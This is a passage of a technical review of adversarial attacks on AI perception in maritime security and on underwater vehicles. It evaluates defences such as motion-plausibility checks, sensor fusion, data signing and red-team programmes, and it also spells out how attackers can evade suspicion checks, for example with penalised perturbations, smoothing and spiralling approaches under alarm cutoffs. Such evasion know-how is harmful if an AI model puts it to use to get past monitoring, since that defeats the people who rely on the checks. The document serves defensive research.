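$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\; \Big[L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big) - \lambda\, D(x+\delta)\Big].$$

$D$ is the check's suspicion score, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the attacker gives to avoiding suspicion. The attacker searches for a perturbation that misleads the network $f$ while keeping $D$ low. If the check has no usable gradients, the attacker can use black-box methods instead.

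A simpler way to get past the check is to make the perturbation smooth, though this weakens the attack. If every block of 10 by 10 pixels in the linear ship detector's image has to change by the same amount, most of the effects on the score cancel, as they do when a camera blurs a patch. A change of 2/255 then moves the score by about 0.16 instead of 1.96, so the attacker needs a much larger perturbation. Smoothing probably weakens attacks on trained networks less, since the smoothed perturbation of Peng and colleagues still fooled radar classifiers on 69% of images after filtering.

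None of these checks is well suited to physical attacks. A camera records a printed patch through the same lens as the rest of the scene, so the patch adds only fine detail that the lens can pass.

The system also needs a safe response to an alarm. If it discards every suspicious image, an attacker can blind it by making all its images look suspicious, which is easier than controlling what the network detects.

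### A boat's type and its movement

A second sensor can reveal an attack that leaves no trace in the image. Matching radar contacts with camera detections exposes a boat hidden by a hull patch, but not one disguised as a pleasure craft.

Reifschneider therefore tested whether a boat moves like the type it appears to be. The camera supplies the type, and radar would supply the movement. The speed check raises an alarm if the boat goes faster than a cutoff for its type. The closing-rate check looks only at how fast the boat approaches the site under protection:

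$$\text{closing rate} = v\cos\theta ,$$

where $v$ is the boat's speed and $\theta$ the angle between its course and the direction of the site. A pleasure craft may pass a port at 20 knots (37 kilometres an hour) without heading for it. For recreational craft, the cutoffs were 21.9 knots for speed and 10.9 knots for closing rate. Reifschneider set the cutoffs using harmless traffic alone, aiming for false alarms on 5% of approaches.

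No public recordings of real attacks were available, so the tests used a week of US data from the automatic identification system (AIS), through which ships broadcast their identity and position. Each simulated attack began with the recorded track of a harmless boat. At a chosen distance, the simulation replaced the rest of the track with a run towards the site. The table covers supposed recreational craft that began this run within 4 nautical miles (7.4 kilometres).

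| Simulated approach | Speed check | Closing-rate check | Either check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, 15 knots | 12% | 94% | 93% |
| Direct, 20 knots | 12% | 95% | 94% |
| Direct, 30 knots | 96% | 99% | 99% |
| 60 degrees off the direct course, 20 knots | 11% | 27% | 27% |
| 70 degrees off the direct course, 30 knots | 99% | 27% | 99% |

The combined figures are slightly lower in two rows because they include one approach that the closing-rate check could not score. Most of the speed check's 11% to 12% at lower speeds came from alarms that the original harmless tracks also triggered, so it detected almost none of these attacks.

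An attacker who knows the cutoffs can avoid both checks by spiralling inwards. At 20 knots and 60 degrees off the direct course, the boat closes at only about 10 knots. Staying below the closing-rate cutoff from 6 nautical miles out takes at least 31 minutes, compared with about 9 minutes for a direct approach at 40 knots. The slower route gives patrols and lookouts more time to notice the boat, even though the software raises no alarm. If the boat turns straight towards the site in the last nautical mile, the checks usually detect it, but the median warning is only half a minute.

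Most of the detection came from measuring how fast a boat moved towards the site, and setting a separate cutoff for each apparent type of boat added little. When Reifschneider applied one closing-rate cutoff to all types, detection fell from 94% to 91% at 15 knots and from 95% to 90% at 20 knots. Separate cutoffs mattered more for supposed sailing boats approaching at 9 knots, catching all nine attacks where the shared cutoff caught none, but those nine attacks came from only five recorded trips.

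The radar measurement matters because the attacker can't change it by painting the hull. Reifschneider contrasts this with PercepGuard, an earlier check for cars that compared an object's type with its movement but got both from the same camera. An attack on that camera could falsify both.

The tests were too simplified for these rates to predict performance in a real port. The simulated boats changed speed instantly, AIS positions replaced radar tracks, and the tests assumed that software had matched each camera detection to the correct track. Real radar loses tracks and confuses nearby boats with one another.

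### Alerts at a busy port

On harmless traffic that Reifschneider had kept aside, at least one check raised an alarm on 37 of 757 approaches, or 4.9%. For recreational craft the rate was 31 of 253, or 12.3%. All other types together accounted for only 6 alarms in 504 approaches. A port that sees 200 harmless recreational craft a day, each approaching once, could therefore expect

$$200 \times 0.123 \approx 25$$

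false alerts a day. With only 253 approaches behind the rate, the number could plausibly be anywhere from 18 to 34, and local traffic might change it further.

If one attack occurs each year, those 25 alerts a day mean about 9,000 false alerts for every real one. A guard with a good camera might still manage this workload, but a system that fired on every alert would be unacceptable. Reifschneider presents the checks only as a way to decide which boats deserve attention.

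### Camera, radar and AIS on an uncrewed boat

In *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness*, Walter, Barrett and Tam (2025) ran separate detectors on the camera image, radar display and AIS display of an uncrewed boat operated by the University of Plymouth. The software then checked whether the detectors' contacts matched in position and size. If AIS reported an oil tanker but radar showed something the size of a buoy, the contact failed the size check.

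Each check raised or lowered the detector's confidence by a fixed amount:

$$C' = \min\Big(1,\;\max\Big(0,\; C + \sum_{k=1}^{3}\delta_k s_k\Big)\Big).$$

Here $C$ is the original confidence, $\delta_k$ is the size of the adjustment for check $k$, and $s_k$ is +1 for a pass and −1 for a failure. If each adjustment is 0.3, for example, a false camera object's confidence drops from 0.5 to zero after the object fails two checks.

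The attacks in the table were all designed to cause detections of objects that weren't there. The numbers are the average squared confidence in those objects, so 0 is best and 1 is worst.

| Attack | No defence | Combined sources | Other defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel perturbation | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.20 (JPEG compression) |
| Patch in the camera image | 0.25 | 0 | 0.20 (adversarial training) |
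| One false AIS or radar signal | 0.51 | 0 | Not tested |
| Three false signals | 0.64 | 0.51 | Not tested |
| Five false signals | 0.62 | 0.44 | Not tested |

Combining sources worked perfectly against a patch that affected only the camera, but was much less effective when the attacker could reach two sources. The pixel perturbation created contacts on the radar and AIS displays together, so the contacts could corroborate each other. Chance matches between false signals may also explain why three signals were much more successful than one. With three, the typical remaining confidence was still about 0.72.

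Walter and colleagues write that more false signals give the defence more information. That fits the improvement from three to five false signals, but not the sharp drop in protection from one to three.

In 300 scenes without an attack, the combined system had an average error of 0.12, compared with 0.17 for the separate detectors. But its errors varied more, which suggests that it reduced confidence in some real objects. It could reduce confidence in a kayak with no AIS and a weak radar echo, just as it does with a false object. The study did not test attacks that hide a real boat.

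Khan and colleagues warn that attackers can also target the rules for combining sensor data. They describe objects designed to mislead a car's camera, radar and laser sensor at the same time, and report that few studies had examined such attacks. A second sensor is most useful when an attacker would need different equipment or access to affect it too.

### What an AUV can compare

A submerged AUV has no radar or AIS. It may carry side-scan sonar, forward-looking sonar, an echo sounder and a camera, but all except the camera rely on sound. One oddly shaped object could mislead several of the acoustic sensors, and so could a loudspeaker that covered their frequencies. The camera is more independent but works only at close range.

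The vehicle can also check a sonar detection against the geometry of the scene. An object of a given height and distance should cast a shadow of a predictable length, and a faint perturbation that only changes the network's answer would not create that shadow. A simple search for long dark shapes might also find the shadow of a mine that the network had missed. Rocks and ripples cast shadows too, so the search would be worth running only if its false alarm rate were low enough.

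The vehicle can also pass the object again from a different direction. A 300-metre detour takes 200 seconds at 1.5 metres per second. If an image check raised 17 false alarms an hour and each led to a detour, the vehicle would spend more than 56 minutes on detours for every hour of surveying. An AUV therefore needs a much lower false alarm rate than a shore station, where a guard can check an alarm by turning a camera.

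Extra checks also use power and processing time. The computer in the German study has modes of 15, 30 and 50 watts. At 30 watts it would use 300 watt-hours on a ten-hour mission, a fifth of a 1.5-kilowatt-hour battery. Combining sources increased processing time on the Plymouth system from 0.10 to 0.28 seconds, although Walter and colleagues had not yet optimised the software.

Asking a person for help is slow. Over 5 kilometres, sound takes 3.3 seconds each way, so even a one-word answer arrives nearly 7 seconds after the question. Omeke and colleagues give data rates of 10 to 100 kilobits per second for underwater acoustic links. At the lower rate, an uncompressed grey image of 250,000 pixels takes 200 seconds to send, during which the AUV travels 300 metres. A 64-by-64-pixel cutout takes only about 3 seconds, so the vehicle could send a picture of one object it is unsure about. But transmitting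 would reveal the vehicle's presence, and Omeke and colleagues report that acoustic modems use 10 to 100 watts while sending.

### Poor visibility and deliberate attack

Researchers often combine sonar with cameras to cope with murky water. Alam (2026), in *Robust Cross-Modal Foundation Model Perception for Underwater Robots under Degraded Visual Conditions*, tested this on recordings from a tank. The system had to assign objects to five classes, including tyres and anchors, while the camera images became progressively darker, hazier and more blurred and the sonar images stayed unchanged.

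In the main method, a small network called a gate decides how much weight to give each sensor:

$$z = g_v z_v + g_s z_s, \qquad g_v+g_s=1 .$$

Here $z_v$ and $z_s$ are lists of features from the camera and the sonar, and $g_v$ and $g_s$ are their weights. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies for the five classes, so random guessing would score 0.20.

| System | Clear images | Worst images |
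|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Sonar only | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Both, joined without weights | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| Gate trained on clear images | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Gate trained on all conditions | 0.63 | 0.62 |

Adding a second sensor wasn't enough to make the system robust. On the worst images, two of the combined systems did worse than the camera alone. The successful gate was trained on images that included degraded ones, and it raised the sonar's weight from 14% on clear images to 41% on the worst ones. Alam used the entire sonar image rather than just the part showing the object, so the gate may have gained some accuracy by recognising the surroundings.

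These results concern poor visibility and may not carry over to attacks. An adversarial perturbation can leave a camera image sharp and bright, so the gate might keep giving the camera about 86% of the weight even though the camera features were wrong. An attacker with full knowledge of the system could also compute a perturbation that misled both the classifier and the gate. Another attacker could stir up mud to shift weight to the sonar, then place a misleading object on the seabed.

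The gate also combines its two sources into one answer, which can hide a disagreement between them. To detect an attack, the system would have to classify the camera and sonar data separately and compare the results. Because the sonar is right only 36% of the time, the results would often differ even without an attack. A useful test would compute perturbations against the whole combined system and compare them with blur and random noise that reduced the camera's accuracy by the same amount.

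### Protecting the data path

Cryptography can detect altered data whether or not the image looks suspicious. A camera or sonar computes a short code from each image and a secret key, and the receiving computer repeats the calculation. If anyone has changed even one pixel in transit, the codes differ. A 32-byte code adds about 0.01% to a 250,000-byte image. The code should also cover the time and a sequence number, or an attacker could replay an old image with its valid code. A digital signature lets the receiver check the image with a public key, without holding the secret one.

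Signing the data and checking the signature would stop someone from adding a universal perturbation on a data link, as long as the cryptography is not broken and the keys stay secret. But this protects the data only between signing and checking, so a check at the cable would miss TNO's three-channel pattern if malicious software added it on the computer. The check should happen as close to the neural network as possible, on a computer that starts only approved software.

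Signing sensor data gives no protection against physical attacks. A camera that photographs a printed patch produces a validly signed image, and a hydrophone that picks up a misleading sound produces a validly signed recording.

Model files need a signature, which shows whether someone has replaced or altered the weights, and encryption, which keeps the weights secret and makes a white-box attack harder to compute. The decryption key must be on board, because a working vehicle has to decrypt its model. Special chips can make the key hard to extract, but an enemy who captures an AUV has plenty of time to try. The enemy may also need only a substitute model to compute an attack, so encrypted models still need testing against an informed attacker.

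Software updates can repair a weakness or introduce one. The vehicle should accept only signed updates and refuse older versions, since an attacker could otherwise reinstall a model with a known flaw. Most AUV updates will happen on deck, because sending a 20-megabyte model through the water at 10 kilobits per second would take almost four and a half hours.

In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Nathaniel Bastian, a programme manager at the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), says that security work has focused too much on the model. He lists the surroundings, sensors, data pipeline and communication links as other places to attack.

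### People as a check

A faint perturbation rarely misleads a person, so a person who looks at the original image is a fairly independent check. RAND's proposed spot checks rely on this, but sparse sampling misses a lot. If a reviewer looks at one image per minute, a truck in view for 20 seconds appears in the sample only a third of the time.

People also overlook things in plain view. Reifschneider cites a simulated security-camera monitoring task in which two-thirds of operators missed an obvious event in the area they were watching. Experienced staff did no better than novices. Thousands of false alerts would probably make this worse, because operators learn to expect false alerts.

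The Plymouth system shows its adjusted confidence to a remote operator and leaves doubtful contacts on the screen, which avoids deleting a real boat. Walter and colleagues did not measure whether the display led to better decisions, and Reifschneider likewise leaves experiments with operators to future work. Such an experiment would have to measure missed attacks, false responses and decision time, with and without the alerts.

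On an AUV mission, most human review has to wait until the vehicle returns. Analysts can then examine the original sonar images and find a mine that the network missed. They can also send the vehicle out again, but they can't correct a wrong turn it made hours earlier.

### Official test programmes

DARPA's programme Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) aimed to build defences that work against broad classes of attack. According to DARPA's *GARD*, existing defences work only against particular attacks, and existing tests use simple measures that may have little to do with security. The programme's shared tools include a toolbox of attacks and defences, a set of images for studying physical patches, and sample defences based on common ideas. Its test platform, Armory, runs defences against known attacks and lets researchers vary the scenario (DARPA, 2021).

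The GARD programme was due to end in fiscal year 2024. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that some of its tools had gone to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. A DARPA official called GARD's defences state of the art, but the article gives no measurements from military systems.

DARPA's *SABER*, which describes the later programme Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness, states that nobody has practically demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, and that the risks to AI systems on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) adds that researchers have mostly worked in laboratories, with complete control over the data and access to the model's internals.

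SABER is a 24-month effort to build a red team, a group that plays the enemy to find weaknesses. The team plans to prepare for four months, run exercises against uncrewed ground vehicles for nine months, then repeat the process with drones and write up its methods. The Pentagon's office for operational testing is among the partners.

The rules address two common weaknesses of academic studies. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the red team must consider effects on several sensors. The ground vehicles have colour cameras and laser sensors, and the drones have colour and thermal cameras. The team will also receive different amounts of information about the systems, which should show how much an attack depends on inside knowledge.

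These documents describe what SABER will test but give no success rates for attacks or defences. Reifschneider also cites US Department of Defense guidance that the effort spent validating a simulation should match its intended use and the risk of the decision. By that standard, a simulation good enough to choose between two alarm rules may be far too weak to approve a weapon or a vehicle. SABER's exercises cover only ground and aerial systems, so an AUV developer would still have to arrange an equivalent underwater test, using sonar, against a red team that knows the defence.
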